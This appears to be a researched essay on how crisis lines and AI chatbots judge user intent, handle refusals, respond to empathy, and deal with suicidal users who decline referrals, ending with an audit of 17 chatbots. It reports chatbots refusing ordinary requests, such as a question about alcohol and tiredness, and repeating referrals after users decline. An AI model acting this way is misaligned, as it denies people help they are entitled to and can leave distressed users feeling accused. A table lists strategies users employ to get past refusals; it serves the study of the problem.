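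They also looked at how people reacted when a volunteer intervened, which is the closest any of this crisis-line research comes to inferring intent from reactions. In mild or ambiguous cases, volunteers gently steered the conversation, usually from the details of an assault towards feelings or needs. When the abuse was clearer, they stated what the service was for, gave a warning or ended the chat. Some people left, others tried to hold the volunteer's attention, and a few became more abusive.

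People in ambiguous chats often left after even a gentle attempt to steer them. The volunteer had succeeded if the person was looking for sexual gratification, but if they were a survivor who wanted to describe what had happened in their own words, the volunteer had driven them away, perhaps for good, since people who feel dismissed may be less willing to seek help again. The transcript looks the same in both cases, so a developer who treated these departures as proof of bad intent would count driving away a survivor, the system's worst mistake, as a success.

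Escalation was more informative, but mostly because of what came before it. In one chat full of graphic material, the person first mentioned rape and threatened suicide after the volunteer announced that the conversation was ending. Nason and colleagues suggest that this was an attempt to keep the volunteer talking, which is a reasonable reading of that conversation. But a threat that appears only when help is about to be withdrawn is also what one would expect from someone terrified of being left, so the timing alone would not justify the same conclusion about a user with a milder history.

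When a message is ambiguous, Nason and colleagues advise volunteers to reread it, ask a follow-up question and give the person further chances before setting a boundary. They studied 38 conversations at one service and could not interview the volunteers or the people who had written in, so they could not show that this advice makes judgements more accurate, though it does reduce the harm from a wrong one.

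### The cost of accepting every contact

Crisis lines could avoid wrongly dismissing anyone by accepting every contact for as long as the person wanted to talk. Samaritans came close to this with its "Brenda line", on which women who had agreed to take obscene calls answered under the name Brenda so that other volunteers didn't have to. The BBC's *The unsung 'Brendas' who answered obscene helpline calls* traces the line to the charity's founder, Chad Varah, and his principle that nobody should be turned away. The BBC dates it to 1958, whereas Samaritans places it in the 1970s and 1980s.

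A manual helped the Brendas sort callers into those they could befriend and those they could not. It described callers from boys ringing for a joke to older men who were afraid of women. The playwright Harry Mould's mother, who volunteered in 1980, remembered an older colleague who was asked about her clothes and replied that it had been a very hot day. Mould's mother admired her colleague's kindness, and later learned that many of the Brendas had felt ashamed or embarrassed about the work.

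Samaritans closed the line in 1987. Many volunteers had come to think that it encouraged and gratified callers instead of helping them. Varah maintained that these calls mattered as much as any others, but he could not prove it because the callers were anonymous. His opponents likewise could not prove that the line did no good, but the calls were certainly harming the women who answered them.

Samaritans now says the Brenda line should never have existed, and it trains volunteers to promptly end calls made for sexual gratification. The rule depends on what the caller is doing, so volunteers can apply it without deciding whether he is also unhappy. They will sometimes cut off a man who is unhappy, but Samaritans has evidently decided that volunteers should not have to put up with abuse to reach him.

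Less extreme contacts also wear volunteers down. For *Mental wellbeing in crisis line volunteers* (2021), Willems, Drossaert and colleagues held focus groups with 22 volunteers at a Dutch crisis line and interviewed eight who had left. The volunteers mentioned irritation and frustration more than any other negative emotions. Callers provoked these feelings by being manipulative, drunk or accusing, inventing stories, telling the same story every day or, for some volunteers, washing the dishes during the call.

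Several of the habits that irritated volunteers could equally be signs of trouble. Volunteers complained of passive callers who blamed everyone else and wouldn't take advice, but a person who has lost hope might sound the same. One volunteer described a caller who cheerfully announced that they would just have to put an end to their life, and took this as an attempt to shock. The volunteer may have been right, but a cheerful tone is a poor reason to ignore what the caller said. Under the American procedure, the volunteer would ask about a plan.

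Crisis lines can reduce this strain even if volunteers get no better at judging contacts. In a 2023 survey by CrisisCrowd, many crisis counsellors wanted to hear how experienced colleagues handle abusive contacts, including when to end one. Nason and colleagues recommend that supervisors check on volunteers after disturbing chats. Chatbots need neither kind of support, and can be more patient with abuse than Samaritans could ask its Brenda volunteers to be.

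Other callers lose out as well. In 2014, the Australian crisis line Lifeline received 884,000 crisis calls and answered 735,000, leaving about 149,000 unanswered. In *Frequent callers to telephone helplines*, Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues (2016) examined 411,725 calls from an 18-month period. They defined a frequent caller as anyone who rang at a rate of about 20 times a month for more than a week. The 2,594 people who met this definition were 3% of callers but made 60% of the calls, averaging about 95 each. The other callers averaged fewer than two.

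Pirkis and colleagues found that frequent callers to Lifeline were "by no means just 'time wasters'". In the call records, suicidality, self-harm and mental health problems were all associated with calling frequently. Among 69 frequent callers who answered a survey, 59% said there had been nobody else they could talk to and 39% said they were in an immediate crisis. Most also said that they regularly rang to let Lifeline know how they were feeling, so a habitual caller could still be in real need.

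Pirkis and colleagues concluded that, even for callers in genuine need, anonymous and unrestricted access was reinforcing the habit of calling without meeting the need behind it. They proposed giving each frequent caller who agreed one specially trained worker, set times to call and better links to other care. Earlier studies had found that limiting calls or assigning a particular worker could reduce frequent calling. The evidence that suicidality also fell was weaker, and the full model was untested when they proposed it.

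A limit of this kind frees the line for other people without accusing anyone of lying. Enforcing limits on people who haven't agreed to them is harder. At Samaritans, where an average branch had around 80 volunteers, restricted callers could try another branch, change their story or hang up when they recognised the voice that answered.

Chatbots mostly avoid the shortage of lines, because one user's tenth conversation of the day doesn't keep another user waiting. The worry about reinforcement remains, because a chatbot is always available, never shows impatience with a frequent user, and could become a lonely person's habit more easily than a telephone line.

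## What reactions to empathy and refusal show

Comforting a user and seeing what they do next is probably not a reliable test of their sincerity. The test assumes that someone in real distress will soften when a chatbot is kind, while a manipulator, who never wanted kindness, will go straight back to the request. Samaritans volunteers tried something similar when they doubted a call and turned the conversation towards feelings. The test works only if comfort calms most distressed people and few of them return to what they asked for. The evidence for the first condition is mixed, and the second seems false.

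### Whether comfort calms people

Psychologists use "validation" for telling someone their feelings make sense, and "invalidation" for telling them their feelings are wrong or out of place. Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *The who and what of validation*, describe several experiments that compared the two. In one, nurses with back pain talked about it in an interview. Those who received validating replies became less frustrated and angry, and those who received invalidating replies became more so. In another, people doing stressful tasks reacted to validation much as they did to a neutral reply, but invalidation raised their heart rates. These results suggest that invalidation upsets people more reliably than validation calms them. A distressed user who doesn't visibly soften after an empathetic reply may therefore be reacting normally.

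In Kuo and colleagues' own experiment, students' mood ratings unexpectedly rose more after an invalidating message than after a validating one. The experiment asked 126 students in Toronto to imagine being rejected, for example by a mother disappointed with their exam marks, and to rate their emotions. A computer then told them that either 90% or only 10% of other people had reported the same main emotion. The students used a dial to rate how they felt, from 0 (very negative) to 9 (very positive). Their average rating rose from 4.07 to 4.21 after the validating message, and from 4.34 to 5.46 after the invalidating one. Kuo and colleagues suggest that the invalidating message was a relief after the rejection scenario, or simply surprising. The invalidation was also very mild, and the students were imagining their troubles, so the experiment is poor evidence about people in crisis.

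Among students who generally found their emotions hard to manage, validation improved mood more if they mainly felt shame or sadness, and less if they mainly felt fear. Kuo and colleagues speculate that telling a frightened person that others are frightened too may seem to confirm the threat. If so, a panicking user could stay just as agitated after a kind reply. The experiment can't show how angry people respond, because only eight students mainly felt angry or disgusted before the validating message.

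### Helpline callers who wanted something else

Crisis line callers provide better evidence because their distress was real. *I Called When I Was at My Lowest* (Trail, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 684 Australian men in 2021. Of the 100 who had used a helpline during the pandemic, 92 wrote about the experience. Some had softened as the test predicts, including one who said that the counsellors "really helped calm me and reset". But a victim of domestic abuse called the service useless, complaining that it had cared only about his suicidal thoughts and not about the abuse.

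*Put your personality into the call* (Trail, O'Gorman and colleagues, 2024) reported longer interviews with 16 men aged 19 to 71, identified by pseudonyms. Several disliked replies that sounded scripted. Will, 39, joked that the counsellor could just email him whatever they were reading from. Phil, 71, thought his counsellor sounded like someone taking a grocery order, and said he wouldn't ring again. Henry, 34, asked for the counsellor's name because he needed to feel that he was talking to a human being, and was confused and frustrated when the counsellor wouldn't give it. Samaritans volunteers learned to be wary of callers who asked for their names, so some might have taken Henry's attempt to connect as a warning sign.

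Other men wanted practical help. Andrew, 46, said he had been in no state to make decisions and needed somebody to tell him what to do. Yuan, 33, said that listening was great but that something more helpful had to follow it. In a text chat, a man like Andrew or Yuan might well skip over a sympathetic sentence and repeat his question, which is a sign of manipulation under the test.

Both studies relied on volunteers who described their calls afterwards, so they can't show how often distressed people react this way. Neither study included manipulative callers for comparison. But they do show that someone can be in real distress and still find sympathy irritating or irrelevant.

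### A health chatbot that expressed empathy

*Health Inquiry with AI* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined what people do when a chatbot expresses empathy. In the experiment, 48 people in mainland China read short scenarios about a health problem, imagined themselves as the person described and discussed the problem with a chatbot. The chatbot expressed empathy in words, through visual cues, in both ways or not at all.

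Participants' replies were five to six Chinese characters longer, on average, when the chatbot expressed empathy in words. But the researchers found no significant change in how often participants asked questions, voiced worries, stated their own views or volunteered information. They suggest that the extra characters may have been just politeness. The topic had a much larger effect, with participants voicing more worries and volunteering more about themselves in the mental health scenarios. With only 48 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of empathy.

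The scenarios were hypothetical, so the experiment did not test whether empathy helps people in real distress open up, but it does show how easily people can write as if they were distressed. Participants who were playing a part told the chatbot, unprompted, about gloomy weather, a tight chest and constant exhaustion. A manipulative user could write the same things, so a warm and detailed reply to sympathy is easy to fake. The comfort test can therefore wrongly flag distressed people who want practical help and miss manipulators who know how to sound grateful.

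### Being refused and feeling accused

The best evidence on how people experience refusals comes from *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), presented at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The researchers surveyed 32 people who used AI for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, all in the United States, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. The users had sought support for real problems, though not necessarily in a crisis, and only 13 of the 32 had ever been refused.

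Some users felt accused of something they hadn't done. When one man told a chatbot that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, it replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt it was no longer on his side and began to wonder what would happen to the information he had given it. Another user was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when ChatGPT said it couldn't break curses. The user hadn't asked it to, and found such replies insulting. A third felt ashamed the first time a chatbot refused to discuss something with her.

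Another man had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend. When it refused to discuss something, he was furious and felt he was losing a friend. He later decided it had been right to tell him to seek help, and wished he had listened without getting angry. A system that relied on his reaction at the time would have classified him only as a hostile user rejecting good advice.

Both groups rated the psychological effects of refusals in example conversations on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The professionals gave a higher average rating than the users (4.07 versus 3.64), but opinions within each group varied so much that a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

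The disagreement is clearer in the interviews. Users often found generic advice to seek professional help dismissive. One said it was infantilising to be told to see a doctor, since he owned a telephone and knew that doctors existed. The professionals generally supported such advice because they thought it too risky to rely on what a chatbot might otherwise say to a vulnerable person. They also recognised the drawback, and one said that a crisis number on its own could make people feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them".

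The two groups also explained users' anger differently. The users mostly blamed the refusal, while the professionals worried that users had come to expect too much of a chatbot. Tang and colleagues connect the two explanations by noting that the chatbot's warm manner helps create those expectations. If they are right, the same refusal will hurt more coming from a friendly chatbot than from a businesslike one, and the strength of a user's reaction partly reflects how friendly the chatbot had been.

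### Harm from abrupt refusal

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) argue that a chatbot can psychologically harm users, as well as annoy them, when it cuts off an emotional conversation for safety reasons without preparing them. They call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm". It is secondary because it comes from a measure meant to protect the user rather than from the user's original problem.

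Ni and Yang describe a user who confides in a chatbot and comes to feel safe with it. The chatbot's tone then changes without warning, and the user takes this as rejection. The user may feel ashamed or abandoned, and become less willing to seek help from people or machines. Ni and Yang base this account partly on attachment theory, which concerns the bonds people form with those they depend on, and partly on the ethics of psychotherapy, in which ending treatment without a transition counts as abandonment.

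As a remedy, Ni and Yang propose that the chatbot refuse in stages. It would explain early on that it has safety rules. If a rule later applied, it would acknowledge the user's feelings, explain the limit in plain language, make clear that the limit is not the user's fault and offer two to four safe options. They describe this as a design hypothesis and haven't tested it.

The evidence for the harm itself is thin. Ni and Yang present a theory, and their main example is an anonymous post on the social network RedNote. The interviews by Tang and colleagues support its early steps, since users described shame, betrayal and loss. Helpline callers have described something similar, and one man in the 2022 Australian survey said being cut off had left him feeling "worthless and more alone than ever". Phil's decision never to ring again also suggests that a bad experience can put people off seeking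 help, though his counsellor had not refused him anything.

Some evidence suggests that the hurt doesn't always last. The man who was furious with ChatGPT came to agree with it, and participants in the survey by Tang and colleagues rated the long-term effects of refusals as better than the short-term effects (4.07 against 3.49). However, the participants were guessing about other people's conversations, most of which came from news stories and Reddit posts that tended to be negative. It is fairly clear that refusals can upset people, but lasting harm is plausible but unproven. To establish it, researchers would have to compare similar users who received different kinds of refusal and follow them for weeks or months.

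### Whether motive changes the reaction

For inferring intent, it matters more whether people with good and bad motives react differently to the same refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 480 people in the United States, who each rated eight chatbot replies. Each reply answered a neutrally worded request, and participants were told to imagine an innocent or a malicious motive for making it. For example, the motive for recovering deleted messages from a phone might be to save a relative's family photos or to expose somebody's private conversations.

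The chatbot gave either a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal. The style of the reply had a large effect on how people felt, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Reply | Frustration | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2.30 | 1.88 |
| Vague, partial answer | 3.41 | 2.14 |
| Refusal with an offer of safer information | 4.57 | 2.98 |
| Refusal with a reason | 4.61 | 3.08 |
| Flat refusal | 5.15 | 3.46 |

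Motive explained only about 2% of the variation in how helpful people found the replies, and almost none of the variation in frustration, satisfaction or disturbance. These figures control for how well each reply matched people's expectations, so they may leave out some influence that motive had on those expectations.

The paper also reports that people with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals than people with innocent ones, but its own estimates don't clearly support this. If you add up the estimated effects for each combination, people with a malicious motive were about half a point less frustrated after a flat refusal, and the two groups were about equally frustrated after a vague, partial answer. Perhaps people who know their motive is malicious are less surprised by a refusal, in which case frustration at being refused could be a weak sign of an innocent motive.

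Participants in this experiment were playing roles, and the researchers could not check whether they stayed in them. Someone who really wants to misuse an answer has more at stake than someone pretending to. Participants also rated their feelings instead of typing a reply, and none of the requests were about self-harm. But the experiment compared motives directly, which the interviews could not do, and its results do not support the idea that frustration reveals bad intent.

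Chatbots shouldn't necessarily give vague, partial answers just because people minded them least. As the researchers defined these answers, the chatbot deliberately leaves out information without telling the user. One user interviewed by Tang and colleagues preferred blunt refusals for this reason. She called the softer kind "camouflage" and wanted to know when something she had said had triggered a safety rule. Someone who asks how much of a medicine is too much might also mistake a vague answer for a complete one.

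### Why users rephrase and persist

People with innocent requests have good reasons to try again after a refusal. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built around 398 requests that looked harmful but had harmless purposes. A program simulated users' possible responses to the chatbot's first reply. Some simulated users explained their purpose or asked about a related topic, while others argued, reworded the request without adding anything, or just said "I see, okay".

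All of these simulated users were innocent by design. The researchers took the possible reactions from a theory of how conversations work, so the test doesn't show how often real people choose each one. Every reaction in the test could also come from a manipulative user:

| Reaction | Innocent reason | Strategic reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the request | The chatbot seems to have misunderstood | To find wording that avoids a refusal |
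| Adding a purpose | To supply context that was missing | To supply a false context |
| Asking about a related topic | Part of the answer would still help | To get the answer in pieces |
| Arguing | The refusal seems unfair or insulting | To wear the chatbot down |
| Saying "okay" and asking again later | They needed time to think | To let the chatbot's suspicion fade |

Some differences between the two columns may emerge over a long conversation. An innocent explanation is less plausible for a user who keeps changing their stated purpose to suit the latest refusal than for one who gives the same reason three times. But an embarrassed person may give a false reason first and the real one later, and a suicidal person may give the real reason first and then a false one.

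Ordinary users can also be rude when nothing sensitive is at stake. *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, a 2026 study of how people use ChatGPT, collected frustrated messages such as "thats still wrong" and "ur wrong". These users thought the answers were incorrect, in at least one case because a friend had received a better mark. Someone who writes this way about homework will probably also do so when referred to a crisis line.

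### How a refusal can create the hostility

A developer who takes hostility as a sign of bad intent may be measuring the effect of the chatbot's own refusals. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, none of them manipulative, a considerate refusal might make 200 hostile and a flat one 500. The developer would wrongly conclude that the flat refusal had exposed 300 more manipulators.

If the system then becomes curter with anyone it suspects, it will provoke more hostility and seem to confirm its suspicions. The difference in frustration between flat refusals and partial answers makes the first step of this cycle plausible. For the later steps, *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, a 2026 study of sensitive conversations, found that when a system repeats a refusal word for word, the user either escalates or stops replying. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, a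 2026 test of 17 chatbots with simulated users, found that some chatbots keep repeating referrals, with 27% of conversations still including one after the user had refused ten times.

Some of the people most easily provoked may be seriously ill. *Don't Make Me Angry* (Bertsch, Back and colleagues, 2021) describes aggression in borderline personality disorder as mainly reactive, meaning it is usually a response to frustration, provocation or a social threat. The study concerned women with the disorder and did not involve chatbots, so it can't show how someone with the disorder would react to a chatbot's refusal.

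Therapists face the same problem when they act to protect a patient. One psychologist told Tang and colleagues that clients often become upset when she has to report that they are suicidal, and some say they will never tell her anything again. She tries to repair the relationship, which she doubts an AI could do, and does not take the reaction as evidence that they were lying.

A developer could find out how much hostility refusals cause by randomly giving similar users different styles of refusal. If hostility fell sharply with a more considerate style, much of it must have come from the refusal. This would help the developer write better refusals, but it would not identify the cause of any one user's anger, since nobody can observe how that user would have reacted to a different reply.

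### Asking before refusing

Both the users and the professionals in the FAccT study wanted chatbots to ask questions before refusing. The users mainly wanted a chance to correct a misunderstanding. One suggested that the chatbot say what it thought the user meant and ask whether that was right. He thought this would feel less impersonal and distancing than a refusal.

The professionals mainly wanted to know why a user had made a request. One considered a user who had asked where to find methamphetamine. She understood why the chatbot had refused, but in her own practice she would have asked what the person hoped to get from the drug. For instance, the person's landlord might have offered to accept it in place of rent. Another professional would ask a possibly suicidal user much the same questions as crisis-line workers do.

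A chatbot could combine these aims. It might ask the user who asked about the medicine whether they are checking a prescribed dose or thinking about hurting themselves. This gives a user who is not at risk an easy way to explain, and it gives a suicidal user an opening to talk, which "I can't help with that" does not.

*Useless but Safe?* suggests how much an explanation can help an innocent user. On average, the first replies from the 14 AI models tested contained between 10.5% and 37.6% of the harmless information the user needed. When the simulated users then explained their purpose, the models supplied between 37.0% and 75.2% over the whole conversation. When the users only argued, reworded the request or made empty remarks, the range was 15.3% to 49.6%. An innocent user who only complains may therefore stay misunderstood, and a question from the chatbot could prompt an explanation they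 hadn't thought to give.

However, the explanations also raised ratings of how harmful the replies were, by between 0.6 and 2.4 points on a five-point scale, although no model's average reached the level that the researchers counted as harmful. All the explanations in this test were true, but a manipulative user could type the same words, and the models had no way to check them. The results show that explanations change what a chatbot does, not that chatbots can tell true explanations from false ones, so clarifying questions are much better at clearing up misunderstandings than at catching lies, such as a suicidal user's harmless cover story.

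Chatbots could probably ask users what they mean more often than they do. *Knowing but Not Showing*, a 2026 study using general questions, found that language models recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask for clarification. Developers can instruct them to ask. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes sample instructions to ask one targeted question when the answer would change the safe response, and to skip it when a request is clearly safe or clearly harmful. As the title suggests, though, such instructions change how readily a model treats requests as harmful more than they improve its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

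The timing and number of questions probably matter too. A question that can sound like interest in the user's situation before a refusal could sound like an interrogation after one, or as the fourth question in a row, and the chatbot would again have partly caused any irritated answer. Li, one of the men in the Australian interviews, suggested asking callers whether they wanted someone to listen or wanted help finding a solution, which would be a hard question to resent.

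## What declining outside help means

People with more severe suicidal thoughts are often less willing to seek or accept help, a tendency that psychologists call help negation. When a user says "stop giving me hotlines", the refusal may therefore be part of being suicidal.

### The evidence for help negation

Wilson and Deane (2010), in *Help-Negation and Suicidal Ideation*, distinguish two forms of help-negation. In the behavioural form, a person refuses or avoids available help. The cognitive form is a survey pattern in which people who report more distress also report less intention to seek help. It comes from comparing different people at one moment, so it doesn't show that anyone became less willing to seek help as their distress increased.

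Later papers cite a 1992 chapter by Clark and Fawcett as an early source for the idea of help negation. Rudd, Joiner and Rajab's *Help Negation After Acute Suicidal Crisis* (1995) was one of the first studies to measure it. They compared suicidal patients who completed treatment with those who withdrew once the immediate crisis had passed, either before treatment began or within its first two days. They concluded that the patients who withdrew were a high-risk group, and linked withdrawal to avoidant, negativistic and passive-aggressive personality traits. So some of the patients who most needed treatment were probably also among the harder ones to deal with.

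Most later studies asked students what they would do. Wilson and Deane surveyed 302 Australian university students and found that those with more suicidal thoughts had weaker intentions to turn to family, friends or professionals, and stronger intentions to turn to no one. Depressive symptoms strengthened the pattern for family and friends. *Adolescents’ Suicidal Thinking and Reluctance to Consult General Medical Practitioners* (Wilson, Deane and colleagues, 2009) found that, among 590 high school students, those with more suicidal thoughts were less inclined to see a doctor about them. They were also less inclined to see one about physical problems, so their reluctance extended beyond discussing suicide.

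*Teenagers' Attitudes about Seeking Help from Telephone Crisis Services (Hotlines)* (2006) reports the finding closest to the chatbot's situation. The students who most needed help, because they felt hopeless or were struggling to function, objected most strongly to hotlines.

A negative attitude to help is hard to interpret. O'Donnell, Richardson and McGrath (2025), in *Suicide literacy, suicide stigma, and help-seeking attitudes among men*, surveyed 471 male students at an Irish university. Attitudes to professional help were more negative among men at greater risk of suicide, men with symptoms of depression, and men who valued self-reliance and emotional control. But men who scored higher for resilience, the ability to recover well from stress, also had more negative attitudes. A man who says he doesn't need a counsellor could therefore be in danger or coping well. The sample was self-selected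 and made up about 5% of the university's male students.

These studies show that reluctance to seek help and suicidal thoughts tend to occur together in young people, but all of them are correlational, so they don't show that one causes the other. The surveys also measured intentions or attitudes, not whether people went for help.

### When distress leads people to accept help

Some research has found the opposite. *Suicide Risk Help-Seeking Among Middle- to Old-Age Adults*, a 2023 review, found that people with mental health problems or suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts were more likely to seek help. *The Development and Validation of a Measure of Mental Health, Help-Seeking Beliefs*, a study of Arabic-speaking refugees, found that those with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress had a stronger intention to seek help. Negative beliefs about help still discouraged people from seeking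 it, but only those with more severe symptoms.

The result hardest to reconcile with help negation comes from Motto and Bostrom's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* (2001). Between 1969 and 1974, their team identified 3,005 people admitted to San Francisco hospitals because they were depressed or suicidal. Thirty days after discharge, 843 had declined further treatment or dropped out of it. Over the following years, the patients who had accepted treatment had a consistently higher suicide rate than those who had not. Motto and Bostrom had no firm explanation, but suggested that the sickest patients may have had less choice about accepting. The comparison therefore doesn't show that treatment did harm.

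These findings may be consistent with the student surveys. A student with occasional suicidal thoughts can easily avoid everyone, whereas someone who has just left a psychiatric ward has a doctor and a family urging them to continue treatment. Age may matter too. Refusing help does not reliably identify either the people in most danger or those who are safe.

### Why people decline

*Can Hopelessness and Adolescents' Beliefs and Attitudes About Seeking Help* (Wilson, Deane and Ciarrochi, 2005) tested whether hopelessness explains the link between suicidal thoughts and reluctance to seek help in 269 high school students. Hopelessness could not explain it, even though someone who believes nothing can help has little reason to ring anyone. The students' beliefs and attitudes about professional help could, however, explain their reluctance to see professionals.

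That explanation has not held up consistently. *College Students’ Intentions to Seek Help for Suicidal Ideation* (Yakunina, Rogers and colleagues, 2010) found that attitudes and worries about stigma did not explain the link for professional help among 321 American students. For help from friends and family, a perceived lack of social support explained it fully. *Cognitive, affective and social processes involved in help-negation after critical suicidal thoughts* (Wilson, Svenson and Caputi, 2013) argued against treating stigma, fears and beliefs as the main reason suicidal people avoid help. The study compared 279 people with suicidal thoughts to 279 similar people without them, none of whom were seeking help. Its results pointed to difficulty managing emotions and to how people perceive the support around them.

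Stigma probably still matters to many people. In *Suicide-related stigma and its relationship with help-seeking, mental health, suicidality and grief*, a 2025 review, six studies mostly found that stigma discouraged help-seeking, while two found that stigma encouraged it. Interviewees described shame, embarrassment and fear of how others would react. The review also mentions that the label "attention-seeking" may deter people, which is a reason for a chatbot not to hint at it.

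Distrust of the care on offer may matter more. In *Predictors of not wanting to seek help or information for suicide thoughts*, Mohn, Haga and colleagues (2025) asked 3,251 Norwegian adults where they would turn if they had suicidal thoughts, and 167 (5.1%) said they would not seek help or information. The strongest predictor was a lack of confidence in getting good care. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 44% lower odds of not seeking help. The odds were also 67% higher for men, 63% higher for each extra point of agreement with "If I had depression, I would not tell anyone", and 35% lower for each extra point of agreement that they could talk to friends or family.

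Together, the predictors explained only 28% of the variation in reluctance. About a fifth of the people invited took part, and the question was hypothetical. Mohn and colleagues also didn't know who had been treated badly in the past, so the Norwegian survey can't separate justified distrust from prejudice. Disappointing care is a plausible reason for low confidence, and *When and how do young people seek professional help* (2007) lists bad past experiences among the things that deter young people.

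Users may also refuse a referral because they fear losing control of what happens next. Mohn and colleagues suggest that some people avoid disclosing suicidal thoughts because they could be put in hospital against their will. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, cite earlier research in which 40% of suicidal callers to crisis lines named fear of hospitalisation as a barrier to getting help.

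A Dutch trial asked people in serious distress for their reasons directly. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited visitors to the helpline's website whose answers to a self-test indicated severe suicidal thoughts and who said they were unlikely to make contact. Across both arms of the trial, the 772 people who finished it gave these reasons:

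| Reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor | Share |
|---|---|
| My problems aren't serious enough | 27% |
| The helpline can't help me | 21% |
| I'm scared to talk about my feelings | 19% |
| I would rather solve it myself | 12% |
| I'm scared that people will find out | 11% |
| Other reasons | 10% |

The most common reason is striking because these people scored 32 or 33 on average, and the cut-off for severe suicidal thoughts was 21. When a user tells a chatbot "I'm not bad enough for that", it is therefore weak evidence that the user is at low risk. Self-reliance is prominent in research on men, but it accounted for only one in eight answers in this trial, and men and women gave much the same reasons. Participants had to choose from a list that did not include fear of hospital or the police, so the trial can't show how common that fear was.

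### How much a refusal tells

The trial by Jaroszewski and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much can be inferred when a user declines help. It took place on Koko, an app where users support one another. When software or moderators judged that a post described a crisis, the app gave the user who wrote it a list of crisis services. It asked some of these users how likely they were to try the services, and only 21.8% said "very likely".

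If the other 78% would refuse a chatbot's referral, and every manipulative user would too, the likelihood ratio for manipulation is 100 divided by 78, or about 1.3. In the earlier example, where 20% of ambiguous conversations came from manipulative users, a refusal would raise the probability of manipulation to only 24%. Even that estimate is generous, because some manipulative users would thank the chatbot for the referral. On the other hand, some of the 78% might have accepted the referral politely and then ignored it, in which case a refusal would be slightly stronger evidence of manipulation.

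Denying a crisis was not very informative on Koko either. Of the 1,580 people flagged, 281 said the app had made a mistake. Among those 281, 40.7% of the people who answered a follow-up question some hours later said they had used one of the crisis services. Some may have tried a service out of curiosity, and people who answer follow-up questions are not typical. But the researchers suspected that some denials were untrue, so they had decided in advance to keep these people in the trial.

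A refusal may also apply only to the helpline, so a chatbot can infer little from it about whether the user would talk to a friend. In *Mental health literacy and help-seeking behaviour among Egyptian undergraduates* (2024), students rated how likely they would be to turn to various sources of help if they had suicidal thoughts. Mental health professionals averaged 4.67, intimate partners 4.46 and friends 4.14, but telephone helplines only 3.34.

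### Accepting help and staying at risk

Sophie Rottenberg, the woman who told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, had a therapist. NPR reports that she left her job as a health policy analyst in Washington in 2024 to travel. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and by Thanksgiving she was using the word depression. They attributed much of this to her job search. She died by suicide in February 2025.

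Months later, Rottenberg's best friend looked through her laptop and found a conversation of nearly 1,800 pages with a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry. ChatGPT had recommended 988, but it isn't clear whether Rottenberg ever contacted the line.

In her case, even seeing a therapist did not mean that anyone who could help knew of the danger. A chatbot should take less reassurance from a polite "thanks, I'll call them," which is a much smaller step. The higher suicide rate among Motto and Bostrom's patients who accepted treatment supports the same caution on a larger scale.

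Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. She may be right, since confiding in it could have relieved some of the pressure to tell someone. But people hid suicidal thoughts from their families and therapists long before chatbots existed, and one case can't show what Rottenberg would have done without the chatbot.

### What chatbots do after a refusal

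Nepal, Heo and colleagues tested how chatbots respond when a suicidal user declines outside help. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (October 2026), they ran 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies. The scripted user began by expressing a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide or an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user sent the next of ten refusals, such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". Once a reply contained no referral, the user stopped refusing, asked to change the subject and chatted about medieval history.

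The chatbots recommended outside help in 99.7% of first replies, but they differed widely in how long they kept recommending it after users refused. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first refusal, continuing through an average of only 0.01 refusals. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 out of a possible ten. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

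Persistence was a poor indicator of how much a chatbot attended to the user's safety, as these selected results show. The first three columns of figures give the share of replies after a refusal, and the last gives the share of conversations.

| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Asked about barriers to help | Referred again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 99.3% |
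| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6% | 97.0% | 1.0% | 82.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.5% | 79.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100% | 0% | 76.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but rarely asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 immediately stopped recommending help, asked about safety every time, and usually recommended help again later. Ranking models only by how persistently they recommend help would put these two at opposite ends, but it wouldn't show which one would be better for a suicidal person.

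The severity of the user's opening message had a modest effect on how long chatbots persisted with referrals. After adjusting for differences between chatbots, Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots kept referring users through 1.26 more refusals, on average, when the opening message expressed an intention to act than when it expressed a passive wish to be dead (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.46). Severity had a larger effect after the change of subject. Chatbots referred the user again in 68% of conversations that began with an intention to act, compared with 40% of those that began with a passive wish to be dead, and the adjusted odds were about ten times as high. Still, how long the referrals continued depended much more on the chatbot than on the severity of the message.

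The researchers tested two consecutive versions of five chatbots, and the newer version was less persistent in every case. The drop was large only for OpenAI's two pairs, where persistence fell by about half. The audit can't show why persistence fell. Developers may have been responding to users who were tired of hotlines, or the change may have been a side effect of something else. Whether it made the chatbots worse depends on what they did instead of persisting.

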